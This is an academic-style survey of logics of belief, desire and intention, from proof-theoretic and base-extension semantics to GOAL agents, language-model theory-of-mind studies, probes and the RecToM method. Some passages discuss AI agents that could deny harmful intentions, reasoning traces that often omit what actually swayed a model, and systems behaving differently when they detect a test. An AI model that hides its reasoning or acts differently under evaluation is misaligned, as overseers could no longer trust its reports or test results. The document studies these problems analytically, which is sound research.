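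Harmony is easy to achieve if one allows names for worlds, as labelled calculi do:

- Introduction: if φ is provable at v for an arbitrary world v that b has an arrow to from w, infer B_b φ at w.
- Elimination: from B_b φ at w and an arrow for b from w to v, infer φ at v.

These match exactly, because a proof that works for an arbitrary world also works for any particular one. But as Więckowski (2018) points out in *Intuitionistic Multi-Agent Subatomic Natural Deduction for Belief and Knowledge*, labelled systems use these extra formulas to express truth at a world within the language. Harmony is therefore no reason to prefer DCEC to possible worlds.

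### Having no models

Deleting the semantics of a logic, as the RAIR Lab does, leaves a proof system, and it takes further work to show that its rules give the operators a meaning. Having rules without models is not enough, since that is also true of a calculus whose only connective is tonk. Proof-theoretic semantics in the strict sense either gives a criterion for valid proofs, as Dummett and Prawitz did, or defines validity for formulas in terms of proofs without presupposing the calculus, so that one can ask whether the calculus is sound and complete. DCEC as a whole has neither such a criterion nor such a definition.

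Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take the second route with their structures, though only for a small system with belief. For knowledge, they suggest requiring that whatever an agent knows be derivable outside its own structure as well, so that it is true. For obligation, they suggest a definition:

O_a(φ, ψ) = B_a φ → K_a I_a ψ

On this definition, an obligation and a belief together yield an intention, as in the duty rule. The rules are in harmony because this is exactly what the definition requires, but the definition is wrong. If b believes φ and doesn't intend ψ, then b never had the obligation, so no agent can fail to intend what it ought to do. And if b doesn't believe that f is in folder 3, the conditional is true whatever ψ is. So if f is in folder 3, b ought to delete the whole store and also ought not to. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves call this only "sort of" a solution.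 Harmony can rule out a connective like tonk, but it doesn't show that a definition captures the concept we wanted.

### Bases of atomic rules

The most developed strict account for several agents is Timo Eckhardt and David Pym's base-extension semantics. It builds on work by Tor Sandqvist and David Makinson on classical logic. A base is a set of rules that mention only basic facts, or atoms. For example, let X be the following base:

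- ⇒ in2, which means that in2 needs no premises.
- in1, in2 ⇒ p, for every atom p.

An atom holds at X if the rules of X prove it, so in2 does. The other clauses are:

- φ ∧ ψ holds at X when φ and ψ both do.
- φ → ψ holds at X when ψ holds at every extension of X at which φ holds. An extension of X has all of X's rules and possibly more.
- ⊥, the contradiction, holds at X when every atom does. X is then inconsistent.
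- ¬φ is short for φ → ⊥.

The formula ¬in1 holds at X by these clauses, because any extension that proves in1 also proves in2, and then proves every atom by the second rule. A formula is valid if it holds at every base.

X has no information about a folder 3, so neither in3 nor ¬in3 holds there. If a disjunction held only when one of its disjuncts held, "in3 or not in3" would fail there, and the logic would no longer be classical. Eckhardt and Pym therefore define φ ∨ ψ as ¬φ → ψ, which turns "in3 or not in3" into ¬in3 → ¬in3. This definition avoids the assumption that caused trouble in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's soundness argument, that a true disjunction always has a true disjunct.

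The logic also depends on the form of the rules. Simple rules like those in X give classical logic. Rules that can discharge assumptions, combined with a different treatment of "or", give intuitionistic logic, in which proving a disjunction requires proving one of its disjuncts. Piecha and Schroeder-Heister (2016), in *Atomic Systems in Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, distinguish two ways to read a base, as a state of knowledge or as a definition of the atoms. X seems to mix the two, since its first rule gives information about f and its second partly defines being in a folder.

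### Arrows between bases

To add knowledge, Eckhardt and Pym (2024), in *Base-extension Semantics for S5 Modal Logic*, give each agent a relation between bases, which we can again picture as arrows:

K_b φ holds at X when φ holds at every base to which b has an arrow from X.

For S5, the relation has to be reflexive, transitive and Euclidean. It must also meet four conditions that have no counterpart in Kripke models:

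- (a) Every inconsistent base has an arrow to an inconsistent base and none to a consistent one.
- (b) Consistent bases have arrows only to consistent bases.
- (c) If X → Y, then every consistent extension of X has an arrow to some extension of Y.
- (d) If X → Y and Y is consistent, then every base contained in X has an arrow to some base contained in Y.

Condition (d) ensures that adding rules to a base never destroys knowledge. Suppose K_b in1 holds at X, and let X′ be a consistent extension of X with an arrow to Y′. By (d), X has an arrow to some Y contained in Y′. Since in1 holds at Y, it also holds at Y′, which has all of Y's rules. So K_b in1 holds at X′. Eckhardt and Pym compare (d) to perfect recall in game theory and (c) to its counterpart, no learning.

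Their first paper had a stricter version of (d), which required every base contained in X to have an arrow to Y itself. This doesn't work for S5. Every consistent base Y has an arrow to itself, so the empty base, which Y contains, would have an arrow to Y. Arrows in S5 run both ways and are transitive, so every consistent base would have an arrow to every other, including the empty one. Agent b could then never know in2 at a consistent base, because in2 doesn't hold at the empty one.

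### The card game

*Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (Eckhardt and Pym, 2024) adds announcements. In public announcement logic, the simplest dynamic epistemic logic, [φ]ψ means that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ that everyone hears.

In their example, Anne, Bob and Cath each draw one of three cards, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and see only their own. Anne draws 0, Bob draws 1 and Cath draws 2. Anne then announces that she doesn't have card 1. A Kripke model has one world for each of the six possible deals. The actual deal is 012, and 102 is the deal in which Anne has 1 and Bob has 0. The announcement deletes the two worlds in which Anne has card 1.

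With bases, each deal gets a base that proves who holds which card. For example, base 012 has the rules ⇒ Anne0, ⇒ Bob1 and ⇒ Cath2. All six bases also contain rules for the game itself:

- Anne0, Bob0 ⇒ p, for every atom p, and likewise for any card and any two players.
- Anne0, Anne1 ⇒ p, for every atom p, and likewise for any player and any two cards.

Cath can't tell 012 from 102, so she has arrows from 012 to both. Her reasoning then goes as follows:

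1. Before the announcement, Cath doesn't know that Anne has card 0, because Anne0 doesn't hold at 102.
2. ¬Anne1 holds at 012, because any extension that proves Anne1 proves every atom. So Anne can truthfully announce it.
3. ¬Anne1 doesn't hold at 102, which proves Anne1 and is consistent.
4. The announcement therefore removes Cath's arrow from 012 to 102.
5. Her only remaining arrow from 012 leads back to 012, so she knows the whole deal.

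Most of the technical work is in step 4. The choice of atoms fixes which bases there are, so an announcement can't delete bases and has to change the arrows instead. Cutting every arrow between a base where the announced formula holds and one where it doesn't can violate condition (d), so Eckhardt and Pym let the new arrows depend on the base at which the announcement takes place, and add new atoms to keep the relevant bases apart. Several sets of arrows may then qualify as the result of one announcement, but Eckhardt and Pym prove that all of these sets agree on every formula of the original language.

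They argue that their version represents the game more faithfully because the bases contain its rules, which explain why nobody holds two cards. This is only partly true. A base rule ends in a single atom, so no rule can express that Anne holds card 0, 1 or 2, and they have to choose bases in which everyone has a card. The arrows, rather than a rule in any base, represent the fact that players see only their own cards, as in a Kripke model.

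The muddy children puzzle is a better illustration of what bases make explicit. Three children can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and Anne and Bob are muddy. Their father says that at least one child is muddy and asks the muddy ones to step forward. When nobody does, Anne and Bob each work out that they are muddy. Eckhardt and Pym first require only that each base prove "muddy" for the children who are muddy in that case. This isn't enough, because the base for "no child is muddy" may contain other rules that prove Anne is muddy. In their counterexample, Bob still works out the answer but Anne doesn't. "Not muddy" must also hold for the clean children. Similarly, if a base doesn't prove in1, it doesn't follow that f is outside folder 1 at that base. This problem can't arise in a Kripke model, because each world makes every atom either true or false.

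### Are these accessibility relations?

Eckhardt and Pym deny that their account is a form of Kripke semantics. They point out that it already uses one relation between bases, extension, to define "if", and they see no reason not to use others. They care that atoms hold by proof and not because a model lists them as true.

Eckhardt and Pym's own results make the difference between bases and Kripke worlds look small. A consistent base is maximal if adding any further rule would make it inconsistent. At a maximal base, φ → ψ holds exactly when φ doesn't hold or ψ does, as at a Kripke world. Any formula that fails at some base also fails at a maximal one, so the smaller bases don't affect which formulas are valid. The two also say in a footnote that maximal bases can count as Kripke worlds.

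Later work on other logics supports the same conclusion. Buzoku and Pym (2025), in *Base-extension Semantics for Intuitionistic Modal Logics*, describe the approach as "a direct counterpart to Kripke models". *Connecting Base-Extension Semantics, Beth Semantics, and Ecumenical Logic* (2026) compares extensions of a base to the future states in a Kripke model. The difference is that the set of available rules grows, rather than a state of information. *From Phase Semantics to Base-extension Semantics (and back)* (2026) proves that bases and the usual models are equivalent for classical linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof uses up.

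Bases contain information that worlds lack. Suppose one base has the rules ⇒ put and ⇒ in1, and another has ⇒ put and put ⇒ in1. In the second, f is in folder 1 because the user put it there. But the same formulas without K hold at both bases, so the language can't express the difference.

Bases answer the objection that possible worlds take truth as given, but the meaning of "b knows" still depends on the relations between bases, since no rule in any base mentions b or K_b. An engineer who wanted to read b's knowledge off its program would have to find these relations somewhere, just as with possible worlds. For knowledge, then, these relations seem to be accessibility relations that must meet some extra conditions.

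Więckowski's system is closer to an account that uses inference rules alone. It is a Gentzen-style natural deduction system for the beliefs and knowledge of many agents. In a 2018 talk, Więckowski used a proof that detours can be removed from the system's derivations to explain the meaning of the belief and knowledge operators "entirely by appeal to the structure of derivations". *Proof-Theoretic Foundations of Intensional Semantics*, a project summary from the German research funder DFG, lists the puzzle of the three wise men among the project's applications. The logic is intuitionistic, so agent a can't argue by cases from "either b believes f is in folder 1 or it doesn't" without a proof of one or the other. The system shows that rules alone can be a serious candidate for fixing the meaning of belief, although its rules are not DCEC's.

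### The same valid formulas

Eckhardt and Pym prove that a formula is valid over bases exactly when S5 proves it. For one direction, they check that the axioms and rules of S5 are valid. For the other, they take a Kripke countermodel to a formula that S5 doesn't prove and turn its worlds into maximal bases. Different maximal bases must disagree on some atom, so they first give each world its own marker atom in case two worlds agree on every atom. They then copy the arrows and add others between the remaining bases to satisfy the four conditions.

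They extend both results to public announcements by translating each formula into one without announcements. For example, [φ]K_a ψ is equivalent to φ → K_a[φ]ψ. Repeating such steps moves the announcement inwards until it disappears. (In the S5 paper, they use the names "soundness" and "completeness" the opposite way round from most logicians.)

This settles whether the change of semantics helps with logical omniscience:

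1. A formula is valid over S5 Kripke models exactly when S5 proves it.
2. A formula is valid over bases exactly when S5 proves it.
3. So the same formulas are valid over both.

S5 proves that agents know the consequences of what they know, so this principle is also valid over bases, and agent b still knows the password made from the factors of a large number. The same argument works for any proof system that is sound and complete for two semantics. To represent an agent that can't work out the factors, we have to change which formulas are valid, for instance by limiting the number of steps in a proof. We can then look for a semantics of either kind for the new logic.

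The results also don't yet cover the moved-file example, because b's false belief needs KD45, which none of Eckhardt and Pym's three papers covers. Eckhardt and Pym note that their proof about maximal bases relies on arrows running both ways, and that other relations may need further conditions. In the moved-file model, b has an arrow from the actual world to the one where f is in folder 1, but none back. Without that step in the proof, nothing rules out a base at which ¬¬B_b in1 holds but B_b in1 doesn't. Eckhardt and Pym also leave for later common knowledge and events that only some agents notice, such as a's moving the file.

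### Desire and intention

Nobody seems to have given desire or intention a proof-theoretic semantics in the strict sense. Eckhardt and Pym cover knowledge, and Więckowski covers knowledge and belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord only sketch an account of intentions, which they call "a bit harder".

One could probably extend Eckhardt and Pym's method to Rao and Georgeff's basic logic, in which desire and intention obey only the axioms K and D, by adding more arrows between bases. Explaining intention by rules alone is harder, because it is unclear what its introduction rule should be. Suppose b finds identical copies of f in folders 2 and 3 and decides to take the one in folder 2, as Bratman's theory allows. A rule that led from b's beliefs and desires to this intention would also lead to the intention to take the other copy.

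The ground for an intention would therefore have to be the decision itself. The RAIR Lab includes "deciding" among the mental verbs that a cognitive calculus can cover, but DCEC has no operator for it. With such an operator, one could infer from b's decision to open folder 2 that b intends to open it. It would still be hard to find a matching elimination rule. Bratman expects someone with an intention to plan and act accordingly, but this doesn't follow from b's having once decided, because b may have changed its mind since. A harmonious rule would need a further ground, that b hasn't reconsidered, and DCEC has no rules for deriving that such a thing hasn't happened.

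## Can these logics describe AI agents that were not built from them?

A decision is easier to find if the agent writes it down. If b keeps lists of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted, a can read b's intentions in b's memory without a rule to derive them. Some programs keep such lists, but others, including agents built on language models, contain nothing that an engineer has labelled as a belief or an intention.

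### Agents that store their beliefs and goals

In 1996, Rao published a programming language called AgentSpeak(L). Working agents already stored beliefs, goals and plans as data, but their designers had simplified so much that it was unclear how the programs related to the logics. Reasoning with the logics was too slow for a running agent. Rao suggested starting from the programs and attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them from outside.

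An AgentSpeak(L) plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. One of b's plans might be:

+!has(f) : in(f, X) ← open(X); take(f)

This means that when b gets the goal of having f and believes that f is in X, it should open X and take f. After b returns, its stored beliefs still include in(f, folder1), so the program sets X to folder 1 and adds the two steps to its current intentions. Anyone with access to b's memory can see that b believes f is in folder 1 and intends to open it. Wooldridge's complaint that nothing in a running program determines the accessible worlds does not apply here, because we can read b's beliefs without mentioning worlds.

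De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, blame the remaining gap on goals. In the logics, a goal is a state of affairs, such as b having f. In AgentSpeak(L) and similar languages, what the agent commits itself to is a structure built from actions, such as opening folder 1 and taking f. Their own language, GOAL, stores states of affairs. A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, both made up of formulas of propositional logic, which must meet four conditions:

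- The beliefs are consistent.
- No goal follows from the beliefs.
- Each goal is consistent by itself.
- Whatever follows logically from a single goal is also a goal, unless this would violate one of the two previous conditions.

B φ is true when φ follows from the belief base, and G φ is true when φ is in the goal base. De Boer and colleagues prove that a short list of axioms is sound and complete for these definitions. Belief satisfies K and D, and the axioms for goals are:

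- ¬G ⊥
- B φ → ¬G φ
- ¬B ψ → (G φ → G ψ), if φ → ψ is a theorem of propositional logic

When b takes f, it adds *has* to its beliefs, so by the second axiom *has* is no longer a goal. The definition of a mental state therefore includes a form of commitment, under which b keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or its program explicitly drops it.

The third axiom applies only to logical consequences. If b believes that fetching f will lock everyone else out, locking them out doesn't become one of b's goals, because "has → locked" isn't a theorem. For the same reason, if b believes it must open a folder to get f, opening the folder doesn't become a goal. So in GOAL, as in Rao and Georgeff's logic, having a goal doesn't imply having its expected side effects or necessary means as goals. Ross's puzzle about commands also recurs in a mild form. If b has the goal of sending f, it usually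 also has the goal of sending f or deleting it. But deleting f removes only the weaker goal, so b still has the goal of sending f.

Hindriks and van der Hoek show that the logic for verifying GOAL programs can be embedded in a weakened version of Cohen and Levesque's logic, so one can use a fragment of that logic to prove properties of GOAL agents. Some weakening seems unavoidable because Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe that its goal is currently false, while a GOAL agent only has to lack the belief that it is true, as in Herzig and Longin's revision.

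GOAL, as presented, is less useful for agent a's own reasoning. Its operators apply only to plain formulas, so a can't store B_b in1 in its belief base. De Boer and colleagues point out that this loses nothing for a single agent, because every KD45 formula about one agent is equivalent to a formula without nesting. With two agents, nesting can't always be removed. An engineer can use the logic to describe b's beliefs, but a GOAL agent can't.

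### What a checker has to know

A language model is a neural network trained to continue a text. An agent built on one runs the network in a loop. The network writes a command, another program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the text. The text may contain the sentence "f is in folder 1". In GOAL, an entry in the belief base is a belief by definition, and the program acts on it. No such definition guarantees that the network will act on a sentence in its text, and a later sentence may override it.

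Govindarajulu and Bringsjord faced this problem when they wanted to apply their double-effect test to systems that don't use logic. They say the test can work with any architecture, including deep neural networks, if the system makes certain facts available. Their "gray box requirement" is that, at any time, one must be able to assert the following if they are true:

- I(a, t, φ) or ¬I(a, t, φ), which state whether the system intends φ.
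- ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ), which states that the system has no duty to avoid φ in situation σ.

This is stricter than the test's own condition on harm, which an agent meets if the premises contain nothing about whether it intends the harm.

They use an example of two self-driving cars to explain why behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent's intentions. Each car must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. But the second car has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine of double effect, because the second intends the harm. Someone who can see only a car's sensor readings and actions can't tell from this event which car it is.

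They also reject deriving intentions from a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people don't intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived probability of success, and leave open how these combine. These two factors can't be enough, because b may intend to take one of two identical copies of f although the other is just as useful and just as easy to get.

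STRIPS-style planners meet the requirement more easily, because someone gives the planner an explicit goal that can be taken as its intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a definition of "means" for such planners. An effect e1 is a means to e2 if e1 is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e2. This misses the most direct case, in which the action that requires e1 also adds e2. Suppose b can take f only after locking everyone else out, so it plans to lock and then take. The lock is a precondition of taking f, but taking f itself adds *has* and no later action does, so under the definition the lock is not a means to getting f. Allowing e1 and e2 to belong to the same action would fix this.

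Systems that only maximise a reward are harder to describe with these logics because they have no explicit goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest splitting the system's states into parts with separate values and adding explicit goal states. An agent based on a language model usually receives an explicit goal, such as "fetch f", in its instructions. But the instruction only influences what the network writes, whereas a planner searches for plans that reach its goal. Inferring the agent's intention from the instruction would assume that the agent intends to do what it was told, which is what a checker wants to find out.

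### Asking the system

A language model can tell us what it intends, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's worry about honesty applies here, since an agent that meant to lock others out could deny it.

Honesty isn't enough either, because a sincere agent can be wrong about its own mental states. The logics mostly rule out such errors. Under axioms 4 and 5, if b believes something, it also believes that it believes it, and DCEC's duty rule gives b knowledge of its own intention. These assumptions need to be tested for a language model.

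Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) concludes from earlier research that this text only sometimes includes the model's real reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent.

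Jan Betley and colleagues found more accurate reports the same year. They trained models on examples of risky choices without labelling the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. This suggests that a model can report a general tendency that nobody has described to it. Neither experiment tested reports of particular intentions, such as "I am about to open folder 1". One can compare such a report with what the agent does next, but this would not expose the second car, which could truthfully say that it was about to hit the dog without saying why.

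### Language models in agent a's place

Researchers have worked much more on the opposite question of how well a language model reasons about someone else's beliefs. In that work, the model is agent a and a character in a story is agent b.

According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that such success could be fragile. In a standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief.

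De Haan and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. They wrote new tasks based on Ullman's changes, in case the originals were in the training data. Every model got full marks on the ordinary Sally-Anne task. On the 14 altered questions, Claude got full marks on ten when it reasoned before answering and on four when it didn't. But on four questions from two of the altered tasks, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on two of those questions.

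In one of these, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it on coming back. Claude reasoned that Adu doesn't know about the move, called this a classic false-belief task, and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Braüner's proof about the moved file uses the same argument and has the same weak point, the premise that b has no belief to the contrary when it returns. Claude applied the right rule but did not check that premise. De Haan and colleagues think the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. They conclude that written reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of ability.

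*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one team trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B while the models processed false-belief stories. The probes could separately recover what the character believed and what was really the case. In the notation for the moved file, with the network as agent a, these are B_a B_b in1 and B_a in2. Shifting the activity in the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. This is better evidence than a correct answer because it shows that the network uses the distinction between the character's belief and reality.

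Solving a theory-of-mind task doesn't show that a network represents belief in particular. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond similarly to stories about out-of-date photographs, which involve nobody's point of view, and to computer code in which two names may or may not refer to the same stored value. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the network also does something specific to belief.

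Possible-worlds logic makes this result less surprising. An operator for "according to the old index, φ", true when φ holds in every world that fits the index, would have the same truth condition as belief. The main difference between b's false belief and an out-of-date index is that the belief is connected to b's desire for f and can lead b to open folder 1. A better test of whether a network represents b's belief would therefore be whether it combines that belief with b's desires to predict what b will do.

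### Adding the logic from outside

Several recent methods don't rely on the network to keep track of beliefs and instead make it write them down. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, present one called RecToM. Applied to what a believes b believes about f, it works as follows:

1. A language model turns each sentence of the story into facts, such as "f is in folder 1" or "b is offline", and ordinary code lists the facts that hold at each stage.
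2. To get a's perspective, the program keeps the stages that a could observe. At the other stages, it assumes that a still believes what it believed before, and updates this with any event that a learned of.
3. To get b's perspective within a's, it does the same again, starting from a's perspective instead of the true story.
4. It looks up where f is at the last stage of the result.

In the moved-file example, agent a sees everything, so step 2 changes nothing. In step 3, agent b misses the move, and the last stage has f in folder 1.

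Lei and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from Hi-ToM, a set of stories about moved objects. The questions involve beliefs nested as deeply as "a believes that b believes that c believes that d believes", and each has 15 possible answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from step-by-step reasoning, from the better of two earlier methods that also track who saw what, and from RecToM.

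| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Better earlier method | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.75 | 90.25 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.25 | 91.25 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.75 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76 | 83.75 | 99.5 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 did worse on second-order questions (60 percent) than on fourth-order ones (71.25 percent), so depth of nesting isn't the only source of difficulty. Removing the lists of facts lowered RecToM's score by between 4.25 and 11.25 points. Having the language model update the lists, rather than ordinary code, lowered it by at most 1.5 points. The models can evidently do the updating, and most of the gain comes from having the facts written out. RecToM used about 6,600 tokens (short pieces of text) per question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for step-by-step reasoning.

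Lei and colleagues also prove that belief in their method satisfies KD45. The main step is that constructing b's perspective from b's own perspective changes nothing, which gives axioms 4 and 5. But the method assumes more than KD45 does:

1. Whatever the last stage doesn't list is false. This is the closed-world assumption, which the method uses to find answers.
2. So every formula is either true or false at that stage.
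3. So for every φ, either B_b φ or B_b ¬φ.

This system cannot represent an undecided agent. If b learns that f has moved but not where, the list contains no folder for f, and b counts as believing that f isn't in any folder. In KD45, b can be undecided. The method also requires information about who can observe what, which the benchmark's rules supply. In conversations, the models had to infer this, and they sometimes treated someone who joined late as having heard everything.

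Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, add a vocabulary instead of a procedure. Their ontology is a machine-readable list of categories and relations, with axioms that connect them. It has 22 categories, including belief, desire, intention, plan and justification, and 71 relations, such as a belief motivating a desire. It also records when each mental state was formed and how long it lasted.

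Zuppiroli and colleagues gave GPT-4o thirteen test cases based on everyday to-do lists, each with and without the ontology in the prompt. Nine cases tested whether the model could find contradictions, and the ontology made a difference in two. In one of these, the model noticed with and without the ontology that nobody can check into a hotel from home, but it objected to buying water filters at work only when it had the ontology. That objection is debatable, because people can order things from their desks. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that the comparison doesn't separate the ontology's effect from that of the prompt's wording.

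In the remaining cases, GPT-4o used the ontology to write structured descriptions of an agent's mind. In one, a person receives a request for $250, believes that the request has been made, desires to pay and forms the intention to pay. Such a description is easy to inspect, but it describes a character in the example, not GPT-4o's own state, and GPT-4o wouldn't have to act on it even if it did describe that state. The ontology affects behavior more directly in SEMAS, a rule-based platform that Zuppiroli and colleagues also use, where the descriptions become stored beliefs that trigger the agent's rules.

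### Inferring beliefs from actions

If b has no readable records and a doesn't trust b's reports, a can still infer b's beliefs and goals from its actions. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a small formal model of a situation and the agent in it. A separate program then computes the probability of each combination of beliefs and goals, given the agent's actions. This calculation assumes that the agent's beliefs fit what it has observed and that it tends to choose efficient actions.

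Here is the calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose a thinks b is equally likely to believe that f is in folder 1 or in folder 2, and that b opens the right folder for its purpose nine times in ten. If a is sure that b wants f and sees it open folder 1, the probability that b believes f is in folder 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Now suppose b is equally likely to want another file, g, which both agents know is in folder 1. There are four equally likely combinations:

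| b wants | b believes f is in | Probability of opening folder 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f | folder 1 | 0.9 |
| f | folder 2 | 0.1 |
| g | folder 1 | 0.9 |
| g | folder 2 | 0.9 |

After b opens folder 1, the probability that b believes f is there is (0.9 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.64. Uncertainty about b's goal makes its action weaker evidence about its belief.

Ying and colleagues tested their system on scenes such as a student walking around a campus looking for a food truck. Its estimates matched people's judgements more closely than the estimates of larger models, including OpenAI's o3. But the researchers chose this measure because such questions have no agreed correct answer, so the results show only that the system interprets behaviour as people do. People's interpretations may fit a language model much less well than they fit a student.

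Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines a machine theory of mind as a process that learns, from observing and interacting with agents, to assign a model to each agent or class of agents. The model takes a description of the environment and returns "insights", such as the agent's intention, likely next action or emotional state. It can be of any kind, including a belief-desire-intention model. The definition doesn't specify when an insight is correct, so a model that always returned the same intention would also fit it. Cuzzolin adds eight principles to narrow the definition, including that the model should keep learning, handle nested beliefs and represent uncertainty. Another is that an observer with no evidence about an agent should simulate it using its own way of thinking. This is risky when a and b have different designs, and could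 lead a to expect b to look in folder 2.

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose that a theory of mind is a programming language. Their example, memo, has constructs such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", which can be nested to write a program for a particular situation. Changing the language gives a different theory of mind, such as that of a three-year-old who can't represent false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues hope to compare adults, children, other primates and AI systems in this way. A belief-desire-intention logic could be used in much the same way, by varying its axioms.

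### Do belief terms describe such a system or only predict it?

On a literal reading, "b believes that f is in folder 1" is true only if b has an inner state with that content which plays the right part in producing its behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a view of this kind, on which believing something means having a sentence-like representation of it in a mental language. Ned Block argued that behaviour can't settle the matter, because a machine could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table and have no intelligence at all.

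On the predictive reading, the sentence is justified if attributing the belief helps us predict what b does. Daniel Dennett held that there is nothing more to having beliefs than this, and that the patterns that make such predictions work are real. De Haan and colleagues similarly follow Alan Turing in treating a model that acts as if it had a skill as having it. They add that Ullman's criticism still makes sense on this view, because a lack of understanding shows up in the model's answers to altered questions.

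GOAL agents satisfy both readings. For language models, the probe experiments give the literal reading some support, because they found inner states that carry the right information and affect the answers. Sahin and colleagues' results weaken that support, because the same components respond to old photographs. Both findings are compatible with the predictive reading, but its defender has to explain how the two cars could behave identically and still have different intentions. The defender can answer that the cars would behave differently elsewhere, since only one would swerve towards a dog on an empty road. That seems right, but it makes attributing an intention a claim about many situations nobody has observed. If a car behaves differently when it detects a test, its behaviour in tests is poor evidence of what it would do in those situations.

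The predictive reading is enough for agent a when it only wants to know which folder b will open. The axioms then become hypotheses about b that a can test, for instance by asking several copies of b the same question about f in different words. If some answer "folder 1" and others "folder 2", no single set of beliefs that obeys axiom D fits all the answers, and a would do better to predict b's response to each wording separately.
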